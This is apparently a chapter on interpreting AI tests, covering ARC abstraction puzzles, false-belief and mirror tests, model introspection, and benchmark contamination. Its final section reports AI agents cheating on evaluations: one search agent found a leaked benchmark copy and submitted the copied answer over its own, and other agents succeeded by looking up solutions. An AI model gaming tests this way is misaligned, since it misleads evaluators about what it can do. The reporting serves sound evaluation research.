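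Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that the harder ARC puzzles may be less open to shortcuts. To test whether models relied on the digits, they replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &. Over two runs, the average score of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. As with renamed planning problems, the drop could have come from the loss of shortcuts or from a format that is harder to read. Since the model still solved 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, most of its success on them did not depend on the digits.

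A score can also understate how often a model finds the rule. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid in 29% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40%. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. A tester who looked only at the grids would have counted these errors of vision and drawing as failures of abstraction.

### Using the same rule more than once

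A tester can exclude many accidental successes by giving several test inputs for each rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones. They gave each puzzle three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and checked by hand that the demonstrations were enough to identify the rule.

The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Its score would therefore be about four times as high on a benchmark that required one correct answer per puzzle as on one that required all ten.

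Requiring ten successes can fail a solver that has the correct rule, because slips accumulate, as they do in long plans. If it gets one grid in 20 wrong, it will complete all ten only 60% of the time. But if Qwen's successes had been spread evenly over all the puzzles, it would have completed only about 1% of them. It completed more than that, so it apparently applied some rules reliably and others only partly or not at all. Its accuracy was 83% on puzzles about finding the centre, but below 41% on those about counting, ordering, or telling same from different.

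Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. These tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, even when the puzzles looked different. This supports the view that models represent something more general than the details of each grid. But the states were grouped more by operation than by the concepts the puzzles were meant to test, and the researchers have not shown that the models use these groupings to find their answers.

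A person who has worked out a rule can usually do more with it than transform one more grid. *PotARCin* tests five other uses, each in a fresh conversation with the same demonstrations. For the puzzle with the grey cells, the model would have to:

1. write a program that carries out the rule;
2. judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
3. invent a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair that breaks it;
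5. work backwards from an output to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84–89% of the public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. These three models and two others each passed all five further tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they each passed all five tests on between 1% and 8%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and no group of people took the five tests, so the results don't show how far the models fall short of human performance. For the new puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one team member other than the puzzle's author could produce the right grid.

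The inconsistencies are more informative than the combined score. Even when models had written a correct program for a rule, their responses in the other tests often contradicted it. An unintended rule cannot explain these failures, because the program was correct. They show that a model can find a rule in one conversation and fail to find or apply it in the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it did so in both runs on only 146 puzzles.

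### Small models trained only on puzzles

Some high scores come from systems that can do nothing except solve ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million *parameters*, or adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions or more. Its vocabulary consists of the ten colours and four markers for grid layout. Training it from scratch and running the test took a little over four hours on one chip. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1.

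The developers trained the network on many recoloured, rotated, reflected or enlarged copies of each puzzle. During the test, the network solves several such versions of each puzzle, reverses the changes, and picks the most common answer. The training data included the demonstrations from the test puzzles, but not the answers.

This result shows that a system can solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any ability outside coloured grids, so a high score alone does not establish a general capability for abstraction. The result also makes high scores weaker evidence of that capability in large language models, which may have learned similar specialised methods from the public puzzles.

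Learning from the demonstrations is arguably fair, because every solver sees them. The network still has to work out a new grid from a few examples, which is abstraction in the functional sense, though in a narrow domain. But it practises on recoloured and rotated copies of a puzzle before answering it, which people don't need to do. The engineers also built in knowledge by giving each cell its row and column and by assuming that a rule still holds after rotation and recolouring. The published score leaves out both the practice and the built-in knowledge, which Chollet's formula would count in the denominator.

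Harder puzzles are another possible defence, since Cognizant's network solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, but this defence is getting weaker. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set without a neural network. The system searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, guided by detectors for basic patterns. It writes out the rules it finds in readable form, so a tester can check whether it found the intended one.

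Mondorf and colleagues measured how much a small network depends on extra examples. They trained one with 18 million parameters on the three demonstrations for each of their 1,600 puzzles, and it got all ten test inputs right for 2% of the puzzles. Training it on 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead raised that to 58%, compared with 23% for the best reasoning model. The small network scored higher with the extra demonstrations, but neither system is clearly more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The reasoning model needed only three examples of each rule, but it had already learned from a vast amount of text.

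## Tests of belief attribution and self-knowledge

Words like "planning" and "abstraction" describe something a system does, but test names such as "theory of mind" and "mirror self-recognition" suggest an inner state before anyone has seen a result. Anyone using such a test should first restate what it measures as a functional claim.

### The false-belief task

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, know or want. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The person being tested must then say where John will look for the cat when he comes back.

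John did not see the cat move from the basket to the box, so the right answer is the basket. Most three-year-olds say the box, because they answer from the cat's real location. If John had watched the move, his belief would match the facts, and the answer "the box" would not show whether a child had used his belief or the facts. The functional claim is that the system predicts what people will do from what they have seen and heard, even when that differs from the facts.

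A system could also reach "the basket" by always naming the place where the object started. Changing the story separates the strategies.

| Strategy | John is away during the move | John watches the move | Mark phones John about the move | The question is about Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cat's real place | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| Name the place where it started | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
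| Go by what the person saw and heard | Basket | Box | Box | Box |

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 language models 40 newly written tasks. Half were about moved objects and half about misleading labels, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". Each task had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and copies of all four with the places or contents swapped. Each story had two questions, and a model solved the task only if it answered all 16 correctly. Random guessing between two words would achieve this about once in 65,000 attempts.

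GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3-davinci-003, had solved 90% in the first version of the study. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he also counted the true-belief stories.

The strict scoring may exaggerate the difference between the models, because errors accumulate over 16 questions. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of single questions right solves about 19% of the tasks, and one that gets 98% right solves about 72%. Studies of children usually score less strictly, so the comparison with six-year-olds is rough.

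### Small changes to the story

Kosinski added the controls partly because of criticism of the first version. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had altered two of the original stories in ways that should change the answer. In the original cat story, the OpenAI model gave a probability of 98% to John thinking that the cat was in the basket. Ullman then replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent one, so that John could see the cat on his return. The model still gave a probability of 94% to John thinking that the cat was in the chest. When Mark told John by phone that he was going to move the cat, the model gave "basket" 97%. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, it gave "basket" 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

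This is the pattern in the table's second row. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. A program that answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, however many easy problems it gets right.

Kosinski replied that a few failures on two stories are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, and that a model might fail the glass-chest story because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the second point by changing the popcorn story one step at a time. Models often missed that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But misunderstanding transparency cannot explain the errors about the phone call or about Mark.

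*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people. All three models and the people got nearly everything right on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones. The GPT models did poorly on Ullman's alterations, but so did a separate group of 757 people, who failed half of them. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. If people fail an item, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

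Later reasoning models handle most of the alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for seven of them and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Nearly all the models still failed when the containers in the moved-object story were transparent, or when objects were placed on top of containers instead of inside them. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task in its reasoning summary and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

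The models may have given the famous test's usual answer because the altered story resembled it. But the answer could also be a reasonable reading of the story, because people sometimes walk to where they left something before noticing it elsewhere. De Haan and colleagues used only one story per alteration and did not test people on the stories, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

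Knowledge of the research can influence answers too. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was asked to predict how people would respond to a false-belief story with four containers. It predicted that 80–85% would choose the original container, but 59–71% did. In 46–62% of its reasoning traces, it mentioned published findings, which typically came from studies with only two containers.

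### Faux pas and nested beliefs

A bias towards one answer can produce a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues also used stories about faux pas. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains, and Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no in every story of this type.

LLaMA2-70B did better than people, with perfect scores in all but one of its 15 runs. GPT-4 did worse than people, mostly because it replied that the story didn't specify whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 got every item right. They then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory. It may have tended to answer that people don't know things. GPT-4 was therefore better at the inference, despite its lower score on the original test.

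Some tests cover beliefs about beliefs. A second-order question is about what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and each extra person adds an order. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them on sixth-order questions.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long question can have a short solution. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, that one event settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. A solver can ignore the names and give the cake's location.

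You et al. therefore count the separate events needed to answer a question. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake in a box, then Ben leaves and Amy sees someone move it to a crate. The second event determines where Amy thinks the cake is, and the first determines where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is needs two events, so it really is second-order. In an existing benchmark, Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of the 120 fourth-order questions needed four events. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question.

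On new questions that needed the full number of events, four models asked to answer directly averaged 73.5% at the first order and 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92% to 32.5%. When it reasoned step by step on the half of the questions based on ordinary stories, it scored 42% at the fourth order.

People also did badly in a small pilot, getting 6.7% of the new fourth-order questions right, compared with 41.7% of fourth-order questions that allowed shortcuts. They could not reread the stories, so memory may explain some of their errors, but the difference between the two scores suggests that people use shortcuts too.

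Learning from language alone can make some smaller models sensitive to what a character knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available models, none of them among the leading systems, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. In 14 models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks for", so the wording of a test can affect scores.

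A tester can also ask a system to create a belief instead of reporting one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models moved objects and sent characters from room to room. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for example, a model could put the clock there while she watches, send her out and then take it away. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. Its success rate varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did. The comparison is approximate because people used a drag-and-drop display and had to pass two simple tasks to take part.

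These results support the functional claim for recent models when the tests use short stories or simple simulated rooms, but not when they involve long chains of beliefs.

### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in 1970. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they used it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. After waking, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, and then they touched them often, unlike marked chimpanzees that had never lived with a mirror.

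The test is usually called "mirror self-recognition". In functional terms, a pass means that an animal can use a reflection to find a mark on its own body that it cannot see directly. The period without a mirror controls for the possibility that the animal feels or smells the mark.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, has since passed the mark test. Fish have no hands, so Masanori Kohda's group put a brown mark on the throat and counted how often the fish scraped its throat against the tank. The first study, *If a fish can pass the mark test*, included only four marked fish with a mirror. A larger study, *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022), reported that all 14 fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only with a mirror present. Blue and green marks did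 not have this effect, presumably because they don't look like parasites.

**The fish recognise themselves.** Kohda's group considered whether scraping could be a built-in response to the sight of a parasite. A wrasse normally removes a parasite by biting it, so a built-in response would make it bite the mirror. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports that ten more fish passed the mark test, scraping about three times an hour. They never scraped before they had the mark or could see the mirror.

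The group also tested the fish with photographs. According to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a review, fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mark test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture. They also tolerated a picture of a stranger's body with their own face, but attacked one of their own body with a stranger's face. A photograph doesn't move, so these fish were not relying only on an image that copied their movements.

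**The test does not show self-awareness.** In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal thought "self-inspection" was a generous term for the fish's behaviour in front of the mirror. Marked fish spent a lot of time beside it, often turned so that they could have seen the mark, but it was hard to tell whether they were looking at themselves. They also swam upside down and repeated some odd movements hundreds of times a day, and it is unclear what this means. De Waal prefers to think of self-awareness as a matter of degree.

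An older experiment supports the second response. In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at spots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to locate spots. The pigeons then used a mirror to find marks on their bodies that they could not see directly. An animal can therefore acquire the behaviour by combining two trained skills.

The two responses are partly compatible. The fish experiments give good evidence for the functional claim, although the main ones come from one research group. Neither they nor Gallup's chimpanzee experiment shows that the animals have a concept of themselves. Failing the test is also weak evidence that an animal or person lacks self-recognition. In a 2011 study, nearly all of 82 young children in Kenya did not touch or remove the mark, and many froze in front of the mirror.

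### What a model's account of itself is worth

Language models, unlike fish, can answer questions about themselves. But these answers have the same weakness as models' explanations of their reasoning, because the training data contain many people's descriptions of their own minds. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. A model with no access to its own states may therefore be almost as likely to say "I'm not certain about this" as a model with access, so the statement would be weak evidence of access.

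A self-report can also be fluent but wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

A better test asks about something that the tester can check and that human writing doesn't reveal.

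### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model's own behaviour meets both conditions. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models to predict what they would do in imaginary situations. A question might list some animals and ask what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it had to continue the list. They then gave the model the real task and compared its answer with its prediction.

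The researchers first trained each model on many examples of its own behaviour. A model could learn from that record that it tends to say "elephant", just as an outsider could. As a control, they trained a second model on the same record. If the first model had no other information about itself, the second should predict the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does.

On new kinds of question, Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. Llama therefore seems to have used information that was not in the record. It may have worked out its answer internally and reported its second letter, which would count as self-knowledge in the functional sense. But it was still wrong about half the time, and its advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such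 as predicting features of longer texts.

The two models differ in many ways, and a model may be better at predicting any system that resembles it. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald controlled for this in 2025 with 21 open models, which they did not train for the task. They compared each model's answers about grammar with the probabilities it gave to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Self-prediction may therefore depend on special training, or on the kind of fact in question.

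### Planting a concept

Anthropic's 2025 experiments tested models' reports about their own internal activity more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produced inside a model and subtracted the average activity for other words. He used the resulting pattern to represent the concept. He told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

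The planted pattern also makes the model more likely to write about bread. A model could write "bread", then infer from its own text that bread was the planted thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it had mentioned the concept. The pattern might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so he planted concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. This did not produce a similar rise in yes answers.

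Claude Opus 4.1, among the best of the models tested, noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. That would make correct reports with a planted concept at least about seven times as common as false alarms without one. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that nothing was planted, because the model missed about 80% of the planted concepts.

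The 20% figure also comes from the place in the network and the pattern strength that worked best. The model usually failed to detect weaker patterns, and stronger ones made it incoherent. Once the model has reported detecting something, the pattern itself pushes it towards the right word, so naming the concept adds little to the evidence. The experiment supports the narrow functional claim that, under these conditions, the model can sometimes report a change that someone has made to its internal activity. It doesn't establish whether the model can report states that arise in normal use.

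### Awareness as a profile of abilities

None of these tests measures self-knowledge or awareness as a whole. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose to stop looking for a single pass mark. They define awareness functionally, as the abilities to take in, store and use information to pursue a goal, and make no claim about consciousness. They suggest five provisional dimensions:

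- **Spatial:** using distances, directions and positions.
- **Temporal:** using order, duration and change.
- **Self:** monitoring one's own body, for example by detecting damage.
- **Metacognitive:** monitoring one's own processing, for example by judging when to ask for help.
- **Agentive:** choosing and adjusting actions to suit the situation.

A tester would assess several abilities in each dimension and use several tasks for each ability. The tasks can differ between systems, as they do between species, as long as they target the same ability. The tester records how consistently a system succeeds and whether it still succeeds under disturbance and in new conditions. The result is a profile, such as strong spatial and weak metacognitive abilities, instead of one score.

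A higher profile is not always better. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots that had either rough or exact information about where boxes were, and could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient.

In such a profile, noticing a planted concept would count as one metacognitive task, and a system could do poorly on it but well on judging confidence. But Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tasks and metrics open, and the profiles they draw for three kinds of system are hypothetical. Each task would still need its own controls. The proposal also keeps the word "awareness", which many readers will take to mean experience, so a published profile would have to list the abilities tested.

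## Test material in the training data

Familiarity with the famous false-belief story may have led some models to wrong answers on altered versions, but contamination more often raises a score. Take a problem from GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics: James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, so how many pages does he write in a year? The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Training could help a model with this item in four ways:

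1. **The exact item.** The model has seen the question with its answer and can recall 624 without calculating.
2. **A paraphrase.** The model has seen the same problem about Maria and her cousins. It has to recognise the match, but can then reuse the solution.
3. **Many items of the same kind.** The model has seen thousands of problems that turn weekly habits into yearly totals. It still has to calculate, but it knows which numbers to multiply.
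4. **Training towards the format.** The developer has trained the model on short word problems with whole-number answers because the benchmark consists of them, without using any of its items.

If a model's training data contains the exact test item or a close paraphrase, the model may pass whether or not it can do arithmetic, so the pass is little evidence that it can. Training on similar problems weakens the evidence less, because the model can then solve problems of that kind. Its score supports a functional claim about those problems, but not a claim about mathematical reasoning in general.

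Children learn arithmetic by practising similar problems, so no sharp line separates this kind of practice from ordinary learning. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count earlier exposure as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by a route other than the claimed capability. Practising word problems is a fair way to become good at them, but if a test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, a system can use that practice to score well without such reasoning.

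In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how far the benefit of such practice extends. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on copies or paraphrases of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It stayed about the same on a related set of detective puzzles, but these are a weak control because Olmo 3 scores near chance on them. Training on passages that merely resembled MuSR items barely changed accuracy.

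The researchers also tried a more realistic proportion, with paraphrases making up only 4 in 10,000 training items. Scores on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. A tester who removes every leaked item from a benchmark may therefore still get an inflated score.

### Searching for traces

Developers usually look for contamination with a program that cuts each test item into short runs of text, searches for them in the training data and flags any matches. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4.

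This search misses matching items that are worded differently. Spiesberger's group used an AI judge to look for training items in Olmo 3's data that set the same task as a test item or gave away its solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set, CodeForces. The best single overlap filter would have removed 6.5% of these matches for CodeForces and under 0.3% for MBPP. Some of the MBPP matches are no cause for alarm, because one of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and a model could hardly learn to program without meeting that exercise.

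Overlap can also be harmless. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of them, depending on the benchmark. Models did significantly better on the overlapping items in two benchmarks, but hardly any better in a third, MMLU. A web search misses any private data that a developer has bought or commissioned.

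Outsiders can instead show a model part of an item and ask it for the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check on a benchmark of real bugs in public software. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced material from some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing a fragment of the task description. The fragment already gave away much of the fix.
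- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the changed lines and the comment above them word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from older public code.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a description and its fix from the task's identification number alone. This is the strongest of the three, since the number contains no hint of the solution.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. If the models had been unable to complete an item, they could still have benefited from seeing it in training, because a model can remember enough of a text to help it answer without being able to recite it.

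Another approach uses the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text. This probability tends to be higher for text from the model's training data, but it is also high for ordinary, predictable sentences. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signals may be much less informative for models trained on very large bodies of text. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), later training on human feedback can erase these signals.

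### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control for predictable text. A benchmark file lists its items in some order, which usually means nothing. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, whereas a model that has memorised the file does, because each item helps it predict the next. The test has four steps:

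1. Join the items in their published order and record the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items, join them again and record the new probability. Do this *m* times.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. Call this number *k*.
4. Calculate p = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

The result, p, is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had never seen the file. Suppose the tester makes 999 shuffles. If none ranks above the published order, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001, which is strong evidence of contamination. If 49 rank above it, p = 50/1,000 = 0.05, and if 400 do, p = 401/1,000 = 0.401, which is no evidence of contamination.

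With 999 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.001, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a version that needs less computation. They divide the file into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring items and compare the published order in each group with the average of its shuffles. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the published order scores higher on average across the groups.

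To test how sensitive this version was, the researchers trained a small model on text containing ten planted test sets. This version detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and missed all three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

They then checked four openly available models of the time against eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. In about 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, so this result is borderline.

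The order test finds only verbatim copies of a file, and the tester needs access to the model's probabilities. The test can also give false alarms if the items are numbered or otherwise have a natural order. Oren and colleagues ask designers to shuffle their items before publishing them.

### Comparing old items with new ones

None of these methods measures how much contamination has raised a score. To measure this, a tester can write new items as hard as the old ones and compare the results. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

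The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult. Zhang's group matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then ran three checks. People trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

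In 2024 some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Scores dropped consistently in the Phi and Mistral families, but hardly dropped for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised answers cannot explain most of its score.

Leaked items also did not fully explain which models' scores dropped. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, but one of the largest drops came from a model that gave it a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their training data contained some GSM8K items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

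Turning old items into templates takes less work. The problem about James becomes "[name] writes an *x*-page letter to each of *y* friends *z* times a week", with the answer 52*xyz*. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from GSM8K problems and filled in each one 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the 50 new scores. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

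A model that had memorised answers would produce this pattern, since 624 is still right when James becomes Ahmed but wrong when three pages become four. But all 25 models took the same 100 original questions, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, every model would score higher on them. Mirzadeh's group tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers in similar ranges. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of the leading models.

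Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Their main evidence is a further test in which they added a clause to each problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%. The drop reveals a weakness in those models, but it is poor evidence of contamination, because the added clause makes the problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

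### Keeping items out of training

**Private items.** The obvious precaution is to keep the test secret. Zhang's group withheld GSM1k but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They also held back a few extra problems, because testing a commercial model requires sending the problems to the company that runs it.

Keeping test tasks secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks by software engineers and AI agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken, for instance because the scoring software rejected correct solutions, and withdrew its recommendation.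 If the tasks had been private, only their owner could have audited them.

Private test items can also be based on public knowledge. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret medical test whose questions are written from published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall the diagnosis without having seen the question.

**Dated items.** A model cannot have learned about events that happened after its training data ends. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically generates questions from facts that changed after that cutoff. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search the web. It started from BrowseComp, an older benchmark meant to require difficult searches. Without search tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of a BrowseComp sample correctly in at least one of four attempts.

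The new benchmark has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts less than 90 days old. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, they scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both. Much of the models' BrowseComp score therefore seems to have come from knowledge they already had, whether or not they had seen the questions.

These questions are laborious to make. Three people tried to solve each one, and the designers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Other reviewers checked that no older web page gave away the answer. The questions also go out of date, because the next models will train on newer data.

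**Items generated on demand.** A program that fills in templates can produce a new test for every model. Somebody still has to check the results, and Mirzadeh's group reviewed ten samples per template by hand. Zhang and colleagues object that such programs cover only a tiny part of the possible problems because they produce variations on the same ones. If the program is public, a developer can also train a model on its output, so the model may have been trained on the same kind of item even if the test items themselves haven't leaked.

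**Marker strings.** A designer can put a unique string in every file of a benchmark so that model developers can find the files and delete them from their training data. This takes almost no effort, but it only works if developers cooperate, and it misses copies of the questions that leave out the string. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly copies of new benchmarks spread through code repositories and discussion forums.

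Developers who try to filter their data also make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Olmo's developers had been reporting scores on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

### Looking up the answers

A model that can browse the web may find the answers during the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three of Perplexity's search agents the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. For about 3% of the questions, the agents' searches returned a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the copy and submitted the copy's answer instead.

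Those questions might simply have been easier, so as a control the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This lowered the score on the whole benchmark by only about half a point, but any copies elsewhere on the web were still accessible.

Older benchmarks have had more time to spread. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark. It answered 97.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 90.2% of the questions that showed no sign of leakage. If it would have got 90.2% of the leaked questions right anyway, the leak raised its total score by less than two percentage points. The largest inflation the paper estimates for any of its six benchmarks is 4%.

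Rates can be much lower in other kinds of test. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the records of tests run by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI. Agents had succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on a set of cybersecurity exercises and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified.

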